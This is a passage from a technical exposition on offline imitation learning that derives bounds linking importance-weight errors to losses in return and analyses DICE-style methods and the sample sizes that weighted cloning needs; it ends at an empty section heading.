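This argument needs the penalty. Without it, each pair contributes $wA_{\nu^*}$, and $A_{\nu^*}$ is zero for every optimal action, so the objective cannot distinguish between weights on different optimal actions. Zhan and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. The agent starts in a state with two equally good actions. One leads to a state that the data cover. The other leads to a state that they do not cover, where one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The class $\mathcal W$ contains the correct weights and a faulty alternative,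 which puts weight on the action leading to the uncovered state but assigns the resulting mass to the covered one. Both states have an optimal value of 1, so the misplaced mass cancels in the flow term. Even with unlimited data, the unregularised method may choose the faulty weights and reach the uncovered state, where it can only guess which action earns the reward.

Imitation has an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning here, because DemoDICE keeps a penalty even at $\alpha=0$ and still recovers the expert's occupancy when the ratios are exact. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty biases the solution away from the best policy, so it has to shrink as the required accuracy rises.

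The theorem doesn't apply directly to DemoDICE, however. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, while DemoDICE's log-ratio reward has no lower limit. The derivative of $x\log x$ is also unbounded at zero, so KL violates the condition on $f$. A chi-squared version with clipped and rescaled rewards would fit the assumptions, if the classifier's reward were taken as given.

In practice, function classes contain only approximations of $\nu^*$ and $w^*$. Zhan and colleagues measure how far off each approximation is by its average absolute error. For $w$, they average over the data, and for $\nu$, over the data, the start states and the next states. Their bound on the loss of return includes the square root of a combination of the two errors, so making both errors a hundred times smaller shrinks that part of the bound only tenfold.

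### Why a good value class is not enough

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one cannot in general drop the weight class and rely on value functions alone, even when the data cover every policy and the value-function class contains the value function of every policy.

In their construction, the agent makes one choice, between a safe action that leads to a state with a known reward and a risky action that leads to a random member of a hidden subset of many intermediate states. From a state in the hidden subset, the agent moves with probability $p$ to a state with reward 1, and otherwise to a state with reward 0. From any other intermediate state, it moves with probability $q$ to a state with reward $p/q$, and otherwise to the state with reward 0. All intermediate states therefore have the same value, so the value function contains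 no information about which ones are in the hidden subset.

The learner must tell apart two kinds of problem:

| Share of states in the hidden subset | $p$ | $q$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | safe |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | risky |

The data sample all the intermediate states evenly, although no policy can reach those outside the hidden subset. In both problems, 1/8 of the recorded moves from intermediate states reach the state with reward 1, 3/8 reach the state with reward $p/q$, and half reach the state with reward 0. The data never include a reward from the state with reward $p/q$, because that would reveal which problem the learner faces. A learner that sees no intermediate state twice therefore gets the same data from both problems. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, loses a constant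 fraction of the largest possible return on some of these problems. This holds even though the value class has only two members and no policy visits any pair more than 16 times as often as the data do.

Some of the data in this construction come from states that no policy can reach. The difficulty remains in a related construction that uses only data policies could have produced, where the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially in the coverage ratio or the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Both results require random transitions, because in deterministic environments a realisable value function and coverage of every policy are sufficient.

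PRO-RL avoids the impossibility result because it also assumes that $\mathcal W$ contains the right weights, but this assumption can shift the difficulty to the size of $\mathcal W$. In the construction, the weights for the risky action are positive only on the hidden subset, so $\mathcal W$ needs a different function for every possible subset. With 1,000 intermediate states and a quarter of them in the subset, there are more than $10^{240}$ possibilities. PRO-RL's sample requirement grows with the logarithm of the class size. That logarithm is about 560 for $\mathcal W$ and 0.7 for a value class of two functions.

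*Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022) avoids the need for PRO-RL's penalty by assuming that, in every state, the best action is better than every other action by at least a fixed gap. Its method keeps the candidate value functions whose Bellman error averages to about zero under every weighting in $\mathcal W$, then picks the one that predicts the lowest return from the start. The data need to cover only the optimal policy. Without the gap, the method can still estimate the best achievable return, but may not find a policy that achieves it.

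Imitation methods start by estimating the expert ratio, so they already need a weight function. In Foster and colleagues' construction, each demonstration from an expert who takes the risky action would reveal one member of the hidden subset. To recognise the others, a classifier would need features that members of the subset share. Assuming that the weights are realisable therefore brings back Li and colleagues' requirement of good features.

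### When weights change the policy

The policy class must contain a policy close to the expert's. If the class is large, the importance weights may matter less than the formulas suggest. They matter most when the class is small, because fitting the expert better in some states then means fitting it worse in others.

Suppose a restricted policy must choose L with the same probability in two decision states. The expert chooses L with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. The first state accounts for 90% of the expert's decisions but only 10% of those in the pool. Cloning with the full expert ratio gives a shared probability of 0.84, the best compromise for the expert's mix of states. Correcting only the action proportions within each state gives 0.36. A policy with a separate probability for each state learns 0.9 and 0.3 under either set of weights.

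If no two recorded states are identical, a big enough policy network can reproduce every recorded action, including the bad ones. This minimizes the weighted loss for any positive weights, so the weights no longer determine which policy has the lowest loss.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this effect in image and other classifiers. Weighting changed the networks early in training, but its influence faded over further passes through the data if the network could separate the training examples. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation restored some of that influence, but dropout did not. They objected that this is an indirect way to control the weighting, since a practitioner has no guide to how much L2 regularisation produces the intended weights.

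A small example shows why the effect fades. Suppose we fit a logistic classifier with a slope and an intercept to one positive example at $x=1$ with weight 10 and one negative example at $x=-1$ with weight 1. Without weights, the decision boundary is at 0. With weights, gradient descent with small steps puts it at $-0.57$ when the step sizes add up to 1, at $-0.18$ when they add up to 100, and at $-0.10$ when they add up to 10,000. The weights make the log odds of the correct label higher for the positive example than for the negative one, by an amount that settles at $\log 10$. Both log odds keep growing, so this difference becomes relatively smaller and the boundary moves back towards 0.

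Later work mostly agrees. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, attributed the fading to gradient descent favouring certain solutions among those that fit the data equally well. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies the weighting of a network's last layer, summarises the theory for separable data as showing that, with common losses, weights do not change the final model but can speed up convergence when the data are imbalanced. It also cites evidence that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones.

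A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that importance weighting had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10 images. It found no effect from weighting the loss on an imbalanced version of the dataset. On separable synthetic data, neither L2 regularisation nor dropout made much difference after 10,000 passes, so how much L2 helps probably depends on its strength.

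Two kinds of remedy have support. One is early stopping, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) discusses and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies. The other applies the weight to the network's output instead of the loss. Importance tempering, which the survey describes, adjusts the temperature of the softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities. The vector scaling loss also changes the outputs themselves. These methods come from classification, where a weight usually belongs to a whole class, while in imitation it belongs to a single state-action pair.

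Importance weights can lose their influence in offline imitation if the policy network is large enough to memorise the data. Li and colleagues' robot policies have two hidden layers of 256 units, which makes nearly 100,000 parameters for the ant. Their largest dataset has a million state-action pairs with eight action numbers each, too many for the network to reproduce, so the weights should keep their influence. The sixteen-trajectory dataset has only about 128,000 action numbers, and a million training steps with batches of 256 pass over it about 16,000 times. The network may well memorise that dataset, though parameter counts are only a rough guide. The risk is greater for a project that trains a much larger policy on a similar amount of data.

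Giving a pair a weight of exactly zero avoids the problem, because the network never trains on the pair and so cannot memorise it. This may be one reason the corrected ratio worked better as a filter than as cloning weights in the IDRL experiments. However, a classifier that memorises its labels would also drop the good unlabelled data.

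## From an error in the weights to a loss in return

Classifier error, a poor function class and unfinished training all cause errors in the learned weights. The size of these errors alone bounds how much return the resulting policy can lose, and the argument involves no sampling.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Write $\hat w$ for the fitted weights and $\hat d = \hat w\,d^U$ for the weighted data. If the policy can take any form in each state, weighted cloning returns $\hat\pi(a|s) = \hat d(s,a)/\hat d(s)$, where $\hat d(s)$ is the total over actions. The weight error is

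$$\varepsilon_w = \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\Big|\hat w - \frac{d^E}{d^U}\Big| = \sum_{s,a}\big|\hat d(s,a) - d^E(s,a)\big|.$$

The two forms are equal because multiplying by $d^U$ turns a difference of ratios into a difference of masses.

### From weights to actions

The total variation distance (TV) between two action distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the part of $\varepsilon_w$ that comes from state $s$. For each action,

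$$d^E(s)\,\big|\pi^E(a|s)-\hat\pi(a|s)\big| \;\le\; \big|d^E(s,a)-\hat d(s,a)\big| + \hat\pi(a|s)\,\big|\hat d(s)-d^E(s)\big|.$$

Summed over actions, each term on the right is at most $\varepsilon_s$. Adding up the states and halving gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^E,\hat\pi)\big] \le \varepsilon_w.$$

If the weights assign no mass to a state, $\hat\pi$ can be arbitrary there, but then $\varepsilon_s = d^E(s)$ and the inequality still holds. Zhan and colleagues use the same argument for PRO-RL.

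A small weight error is sufficient but not necessary for a good policy, because multiplying the weights of all the actions in a state by the same factor doesn't change the cloned policy. In the three-state world, the policy ratios of the half-gradient methods have a weight error of 1.17, yet the policy cloned from them is exactly the expert's.

### From actions to return

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its average over the actions of $\pi$. The performance difference lemma, due to Kakade and Langford, compares any two policies:

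$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

For the proof, follow $\pi'$ and add $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. With discounting, these additions cancel in succession, as in DualDICE, and leave only $-V^\pi(s_0)$, whose average is $-J(\pi)$. So

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

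Given the state and action, the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Each term of the sum is therefore, in expectation, how much better the action of $\pi'$ is than the average action of $\pi$. Rewriting the sum using the definition of occupancy gives the formula above.

Now let $\pi'$ be the expert and $\pi$ the learned policy. Since $Q^{\hat\pi}$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the inner sum is at most the TV distance divided by $1-\gamma$. The imitation gap is then

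$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_w}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of decisions at which the policy can go wrong, and the other comes from the most return that one wrong decision can lose.

The loss in the three-state world can come close to this bound. If the fitted ratio for R is twice its true value and the other ratios are correct, then $\varepsilon_w = 0.01$ and the clone picks L with probability 0.818 instead of 0.9. If the only reward is 1 per step in G, the clone's return is 0.74 below the expert's 8.1, and the bound on this loss is 1.

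### When the weighted data obey the flow constraint

If $\hat d$ satisfies the Bellman flow constraint exactly, it is the occupancy of $\hat\pi$. Return is then a weighted sum of rewards under $\hat d$, so there is no need to go through the actions:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^E(s,a)-\hat d(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_w}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

The factor of one half appears because both distributions sum to one, so the places where $d^E$ is larger account for half of the total absolute difference. A reward of 1 in those places and 0 elsewhere attains the bound.

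Between these two cases, let $b(s)$ be the flow violation, the inflow of $\hat d$ into $s$ minus its outflow:

$$b(s) = (1-\gamma)\rho_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{x,a'}\hat d(x,a')\,T(s|x,a') - \hat d(s).$$

Let $e(s) = d^{\hat\pi}(s)-\hat d(s)$ be the difference between the time the policy really spends in $s$ and the time the weights assign to it. Subtracting the two flow equations shows that $e(s)$ is $b(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times whatever $\hat\pi$ carries into $s$ from the differences elsewhere. Moving mass between states cannot increase its total size, so $\|e\|_1 \le \|b\|_1 + \gamma\|e\|_1$, or $\|e\|_1 \le \|b\|_1/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The expert's occupancy is therefore within $\varepsilon_w+\|b\|_1/(1-\gamma)$ of the policy's, and

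$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\Big[\varepsilon_w+\frac{\|b\|_1}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

With $b=0$ this is the flow-constrained bound. The expert's occupancy $d^E$ has no flow violation, and changing it into $\hat d$ alters the outflows by at most $\varepsilon_w$ in total and the inflows by at most $\gamma\varepsilon_w$, so $\|b\|_1\le(1+\gamma)\varepsilon_w$. Substituting this gives $\varepsilon_w/(1-\gamma)^2$ again.

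The same relation appears in work on linear programming for reinforcement learning. A lemma in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Linear-Programming with Error-Bound Induced Constraints* (2022) relates the violation of the flow equations to the difference between the return a candidate distribution predicts and the return its policy earns. If $b(s)$ is the violation in state $s$, the paper measures the total violation by maximizing $\sum_s x(s)b(s)$ over multipliers $x(s)$ between $-1$ and 1, which gives exactly $\|b\|_1$. A small class of multipliers cannot reach this maximum for every $b$. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) enforces only certain combinations of the flow equations, so it needs an extra assumption to ensure that a small violation of the combinations implies a small violation in the individual states.

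### What the missing horizon factor is worth

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_w=0.1$, the general bound on the loss in return is 10. This is the largest possible return, so the bound is vacuous. The flow-constrained bound is 0.5.

This compares two sets of weights with the same error, and the constraint does not reduce the loss from a given mistake. The clone that picks L with probability 0.818 loses 0.74 however the learner arrived at it. Its true occupancy differs from the expert's by 0.164, about sixteen times the weight error of 0.01 that produced it. Without the constraint, a small weight error can produce a harmful mistake in a state where the agent spends little time. Weights that obey the constraint must also account for the effects of that mistake in later states, so their error reflects the loss.

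Enforcing the constraint also changes $\varepsilon_w$. The table uses the two faulty estimates from the derivation of DemoDICE, each with a ratio of 2 where the correct ratio is 3.6. The reward in G is again 1.

| Faulty ratio | Method | $\varepsilon_w$ | Bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Direct weighting | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| L | DemoDICE, $\alpha=0$ | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| G | Direct weighting | 0.36 | 36 | 0 |
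| G | DemoDICE, $\alpha=0$ | 0.117 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

In the second pair of rows, the constraint reduces the weight error by two thirds and makes a vacuous bound useful, but the policy gets worse. The bound covers the worst case, so it doesn't reflect that direct weighting's only error was in a state with no decision to make.

If no single action changes $Q^{\hat\pi}$ by more than $R$, the general bound becomes $R\,\varepsilon_w/(1-\gamma)$. In the numerical example, $R=1$ gives 1.0, only twice the flow-constrained bound. Foster and colleagues describe a quantity similar to $R$ for interactive imitation, the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. When this quantity is small, the error of an algorithm that can query the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. The flow constraint therefore helps most in tasks where an early mistake is hard to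 undo.

### The same bounds in KL

Many estimators control the KL divergence instead of the absolute error. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)/2}$, converts one into the other. Rescale the weights to average one and let $\kappa = \mathrm{KL}(d^E\|\hat d)$. Then $\varepsilon_w\le\sqrt{2\kappa}$, and the imitation gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \text{ in general,}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}}\ \text{ under the flow constraint.}$$

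A KL error of 0.005 corresponds to the weight error of 0.1 used above. The inequality also holds with the arguments of the divergence swapped, as in DemoDICE. A small weight error does not guarantee a small $\kappa$, because $\kappa$ is infinite if the weights are zero on any pair the expert visits, however rarely.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derived the linear bound for Ho and Ermon's method, which matches occupancies by running the policy. They caution that the result does not make that method better than cloning overall. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) proves that fitted ratios converge in KL, up to approximation and sampling error, under the central assumption that the function class contains the ratio. The result is for estimating the return of a known policy, so an imitation method could not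 use it unchanged.

KL also gives the best theoretical argument for the flow constraint. With $\alpha=0$, DemoDICE looks for the occupancy $d'$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(d'\|\hat d)$, where $\hat d$ is now the data weighted by the classifier's ratio. The set of occupancies is convex and contains $d^E$, and for such a set the minimiser satisfies a standard inequality:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^E\|d') + \mathrm{KL}(d'\|\hat d) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(d^E\|\hat d).$$

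Enforcing the constraint therefore never raises the KL error, whatever mistakes the classifier made. DemoDICE's imitation gap is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the KL error before the constraint is enforced. In the example with the faulty ratio on G, enforcing the constraint lowers the KL error from 0.030 to 0.015. The bound is 1.2, and the actual gap is 0.53.

The guarantee requires $\alpha=0$ and the true transition probabilities. A positive $\alpha$ adds a bias. With $\alpha=1$ and the usual pool, exact ratios still give an occupancy 0.53 away from the expert's, which allows a gap in return of up to 2.7. If the learner enforces the constraint only on recorded transitions, or with too small a class of multipliers, some violation remains, and it enters the bound divided by $2(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a violation of 0.01 can reduce the return as much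 as a weight error of 0.1.

### What the classifier's loss says about the weight error

The error should be averaged over the pool because each sample affects the policy in proportion to its weight and its frequency in the pool. An average over the expert data would miss errors on pairs the expert never visits. Suppose the expert always picks L and the fitted weight is 4 everywhere. This weight is correct on L and G, so the average error over the expert data is zero. But constant weights make the clone copy the pool, which picks L only a quarter of the time. The average error over the pool is 3, because R and B make up three quarters of the data and should have weight zero. The largest error over all pairs would be too strict a measure, since an error of 100 on a thousandth of the pool adds only 0.1 to $\varepsilon_w$.

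The classifier minimises log loss, however, which barely penalises errors in large weights. To see how much weight error a small excess loss allows, take a pair with expert ratio $w$, and let the fitted weight be wrong by a small fraction $\rho$. The pair contributes $d^U w\rho$ to the weight error, and raises the log loss by about

$$d^U\,\frac{w}{2(1+w)}\,\rho^2.$$

For large $w$ the fraction is close to one half, so the increase in loss hardly depends on $w$, while the weight error is proportional to it. Adding up the pairs with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for small errors and ratios no larger than $W$,

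$$\varepsilon_w \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2(1+W)\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

For example, suppose all the expert's behaviour falls on pairs with ratio 100, which make up 1% of the pool, and the fitted weight is 20% too high on half of them and 20% too low on the rest. Then $\varepsilon_w=0.2$, which allows a gap of 20 without the flow constraint, but the log loss is about 0.0002 above its minimum of 0.056. If the ratio were 2 and the pairs made up half the pool, the same weight error would raise the loss by 0.007, more than thirty times as much.

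If the pool contains one expert trajectory and a thousand others, the cap on the ratios is about 1,000, and the formula guarantees $\varepsilon_w\le0.1$ only if the excess loss is at most about 0.000005. A validation loss that looks converged is weak evidence that the excess loss is that small.

### Adding the error from fitting the policy

So far the policy has been exactly $\hat\pi$. In practice a network trained by weighted cloning gives a different policy $\tilde\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the average TV distance between $\tilde\pi$ and $\hat\pi$. Without the flow constraint, we measure it on the expert's states, and the triangle inequality gives a gap of at most $(\varepsilon_w+\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)^2$. When $\hat d$ obeys the constraint, we measure it on the states of $\hat\pi$ and apply the performance difference lemma to $\hat\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$:

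$$J(\pi^E)-J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_w}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term keeps both horizon factors. At $\gamma=0.9$, a fitting error of 0.01 can reduce the return by 1.0, twice as much as a weight error of 0.1 can. The flow constraint makes the cloning target consistent, but it doesn't prevent the cloned policy's own mistakes from compounding.

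Weighted cloning minimises log loss, and its excess over the best possible value is $\ell = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat d}[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\tilde\pi)]$ when the weights average one. Pinsker's inequality gives $\varepsilon_\pi\le\sqrt{\ell/2}$, but comparing whole trajectories does better. Let a trajectory stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Its final state-action pair then has exactly the policy's occupancy as its distribution. The average trajectory contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions, so the KL divergence between the trajectories of $\hat\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ is $\ell/(1-\gamma)$. The final pairs cannot differ by more than the whole trajectories do. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, prove the fixed-length version of this for every f-divergence. The fitting term becomes

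$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2}},$$

which is 3.2 times smaller at $\gamma=0.9$ than the term that comes from Pinsker's inequality alone.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows that this difference is real. Their world has the same three states, with a reward of 1 in one absorbing state and $-1$ in the other. The expert chooses the better one with probability 0.9 and the clone with probability 0.85, so the gap is $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. They offer this as proof that the quadratic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable. It is, for the bound in TV, which *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) states and which equals $0.1/(1-\gamma)$ here. The bound in their theorem uses the square root of KL, and it drifts away from the true gap as the horizon grows:

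| | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Bound through whole trajectories | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| Bound in Xu and colleagues' theorem | 9.3 | 295 |

Foster and colleagues also analyse cloning at the level of whole trajectories. They find that when every step can carry a reward, quadratic dependence on the length of the task is unavoidable for a stochastic expert but not for a deterministic one. This dependence disappears if mistakes are recoverable.

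Fitting also introduces an error that $\varepsilon_w$ does not capture, because the formula for $\hat\pi$ contains $d^U$ and the learner has only samples from it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) constructs a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which a well-behaved ratio still leads to a suboptimal policy with constant probability when samples replace the true distribution. The paper concludes that optimising the policy directly is better than extracting it from a ratio.

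### How published analyses make this step

Zhan and colleagues follow the general route, from weights to actions to return. They multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so their bound shows one horizon factor where the formulas here have two. In the units used here, it is

$$J(\pi^*_\alpha)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\big[(\hat w-w^*_\alpha)^2\big]},$$

where $w^*_\alpha$ and $\pi^*_\alpha$ are the solution of their penalised problem. Part of the factor of 2 comes from bounding $Q$ by its size rather than its range. The squared error comes from their method, since the strongly convex penalty controls that quantity. It is never smaller than the average absolute error and can be much larger. An error of 100 on a thousandth of the pool is 0.1 by the absolute measure and 3.2 by theirs. To apply the result to imitation, one would add the distance between $w^*_\alpha$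 and the expert ratio.

Their objective includes the flow constraint, but their weights come from a restricted class and might not satisfy it exactly, so they cannot use the shorter route.

Zhan and colleagues also handle the policy-fitting step, without maximum likelihood. Likelihood-based cloning needs a small KL divergence between the target and the best policy in the class, which their guarantee on the weights does not provide. They instead use test functions $h(s,a)$ with values between $-1$ and 1. For any two policies, some $h$ has averages under them that differ by exactly the sum of absolute differences between their action probabilities. The algorithm compares each policy with the weighted data and picks the one whose largest difference over all test functions is smallest. This adds a separate fitting term to the bound and raises the constant on the weight term from 4 to 50. The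 policy class must contain $\pi^*_\alpha$ but need not contain $\hat\pi$, which changes with every dataset.

Ma and colleagues stop much earlier. Their finite-sample guarantee for SMODICE's closed form limits only the error in the multiplier $\nu$. Its leading coefficient is

$$\frac{2(2+R_{\max})(2+\gamma)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4D_{\min}^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest log ratio and $D_{\min}$ the smallest probability of any pair in the data. For the three-state pool this is about 270 million, before a factor that shrinks with the number of samples. The proof also treats $R_{\max}$ as a limit on the size of the reward, which fails in states the expert rarely visits, where the log ratio is strongly negative.

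A chi-squared weight is linear in $\nu$ until clipping, so an error of at most $\epsilon$ in $\nu$ changes each weight by at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. The general bound then limits the loss in return relative to SMODICE's own solution to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which brings the total to six horizon factors. This bound would still omit the error from using estimated transitions in the weight formula and the distance between SMODICE's solution and the expert.

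Li and colleagues do without a weight error, since their guarantee for a deterministic expert depends only on the order of the weights.

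## How many samples the guarantees need

The bounds on return become useful once there are enough samples to make the weight error small. The number needed depends on how uneven the weights are, whether the learner knows or must estimate them, and how much of the data comes from the expert.

### Averages over weighted samples

Weighted cloning minimises an average over samples in place of an average over the expert's distribution. Take $n$ independent samples from the pool, with losses $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and weights $w$ between 0 and $W$ that average one. Two standard inequalities limit how far the true weighted loss $\mathbb{E}[w\ell]$ can lie above the sample average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

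$$W\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ (Hoeffding)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2W\log(1/\delta)}{3n}\ \text{ (Bernstein)}.$$

Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest weight, while the main term of Bernstein's depends on the mean squared weight. Suppose 1% of 1,000 samples are expert-like and have weight 100, and the rest have weight 0. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 3.9 and Bernstein's by 1.0, both too large to be informative about a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 64,000 samples with Bernstein's inequality and 1.5 million with Hoeffding's.

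Hoeffding's bound grows in proportion to $W$. Since the weights average one, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is at most $W$, so Bernstein's main term grows no faster than $\sqrt W$ and is smaller than Hoeffding's bound whenever $W$ exceeds 4. In the three-state world, the largest weight is 3.6 and the two bounds are about equal. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's is 0.14 and Bernstein's is 0.15.

The same calculation justifies the effective sample size used earlier, $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, because the variance of the weighted average is at most $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$, compared with at most $1/n$ without weights. In the three-state pool the mean squared weight is $0.25\times3.6^2+0.75\times0.133^2\approx3.25$, so 1,000 samples count as about 307. In the example with 1% expert-like pairs, 1,000 samples count as 10.

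Putting the demonstrations into the pool sets a floor on this number. Suppose the pool has $n_E$ expert samples and $n_S$ unlabelled ones, and the expert's distribution is at most $\mu$ times that of the unlabelled data at every pair. With $\eta$ the expert fraction of the pool, the ratio $d^E/d^U$ is then at most $1/(\eta+(1-\eta)/\mu)$, and so is the mean squared weight. The effective sample size is therefore at least

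$$n_E+\frac{n_S}{\mu}.$$

With exact weights, adding logs never leaves the learner with fewer effective samples than the demonstrations alone, however bad the logs are.

These guarantees assume independent samples, but successive steps of one trajectory are not independent. A thousand steps from one demonstration therefore carry less information than one step from each of a thousand demonstrations, so the cautious choice is to count trajectories rather than steps as samples.

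### Choosing a policy when the weights are known

A learner does not evaluate one fixed policy but picks the best-looking one from a class, and the pick may look good by luck. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, extended Bernstein's bound to cover this choice. For a finite class $\Pi$ and known weights, the true loss of every policy in the class is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, above its weighted sample loss by at most

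$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2W\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to each policy with failure probability $\delta/|\Pi|$ and adds up the failure probabilities. The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so it grows slowly as the number of policies increases. With 1,000 samples from the three-state pool, the bound is 0.15 for one policy and 0.28 for the best of a thousand.

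The guarantees also cover unbounded weights if the second moment $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is finite, but the error then shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For example, if the expert's actions and the logged actions are both Gaussian with the same mean, the second moment is infinite when the expert's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times that of the logs. This could happen if the expert's actions vary more than those of a cautious logged controller. Including demonstrations in the pool keeps the second moment finite because it bounds the weights.

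Their lower bound shows that the error does depend on the second moment. If the class contains a hypothesis whose loss is 1 everywhere, its weighted sample loss is the average weight, which has standard deviation $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/n}$. With constant probability, the error is at least half this standard deviation. The example matters less for cloning, because an error in the total weight that is common to all policies doesn't change which policy has the lowest loss.

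These bounds don't apply directly to imitation. Log loss has no upper limit unless the policy class keeps every probability away from zero, and the weights are estimated by a classifier.

### When a classifier estimates the weights

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a finite class of classifiers that contains the best one, $c^*$. Train on $n_E$ expert pairs and equally many pooled pairs. A standard result, which Li and colleagues use for policies, says that a log-loss fit to $n$ samples has an average squared TV distance of at most $2\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$ from the truth. A classifier's label has only two values, so this distance is $|c-c^*|$. Half of the $2n_E$ samples come from the pool, which gives

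$$\mathbb{E}_{d^U}|c-c^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n_E}}.$$

If no ratio exceeds $W$, converting outputs to weights magnifies an error by at most $(1+W)^2$, so the weight error $\varepsilon_w$ is at most $(1+W)^2$ times the right-hand side. This is a crude step, because it assumes that the classifier errs where the ratio is largest. The relation between weight error and excess log loss from the previous section does better. The same fit has an excess log loss of at most about $4\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n_E$ when the errors are small, and so

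$$\varepsilon_w\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{8(1+W)\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n_E}}.$$

The table gives the number of independent expert pairs each route needs to guarantee a weight error of 0.1, for a class of 1,000 classifiers and 95% confidence.

| Largest ratio $W$ | Through the classifier's output | Through its log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 890,000 | 36,000 |
| 100 | 200 billion | 800,000 |

A weight error of 0.1 is a loose target, since without the flow constraint it gives a vacuous bound on return at $\gamma=0.9$. Many of the tests on simulated robot tasks use a single demonstration of about 1,000 steps. Even the smallest sample size in the table corresponds to at least 36 such demonstrations, and many more if steps within a demonstration are strongly dependent.

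Only the expert samples appear in these formulas, and a larger unlabelled pool does not help, because unlabelled data show which behaviour is common but not who did it. In the three-state world, the unlabelled logs would be exactly the same whether the expert picks L with probability 0.9 or 0.8. Estimating 0.9 with a standard error of 0.05 takes $0.9\times0.1/0.05^2=36$ demonstrations, whether the learner has a hundred unlabelled logs or a million. Unlabelled data can help more when the expert is deterministic, because one example of the expert's action in a state is then enough to know what the expert does there.

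### Counting trajectories for ISW-BC

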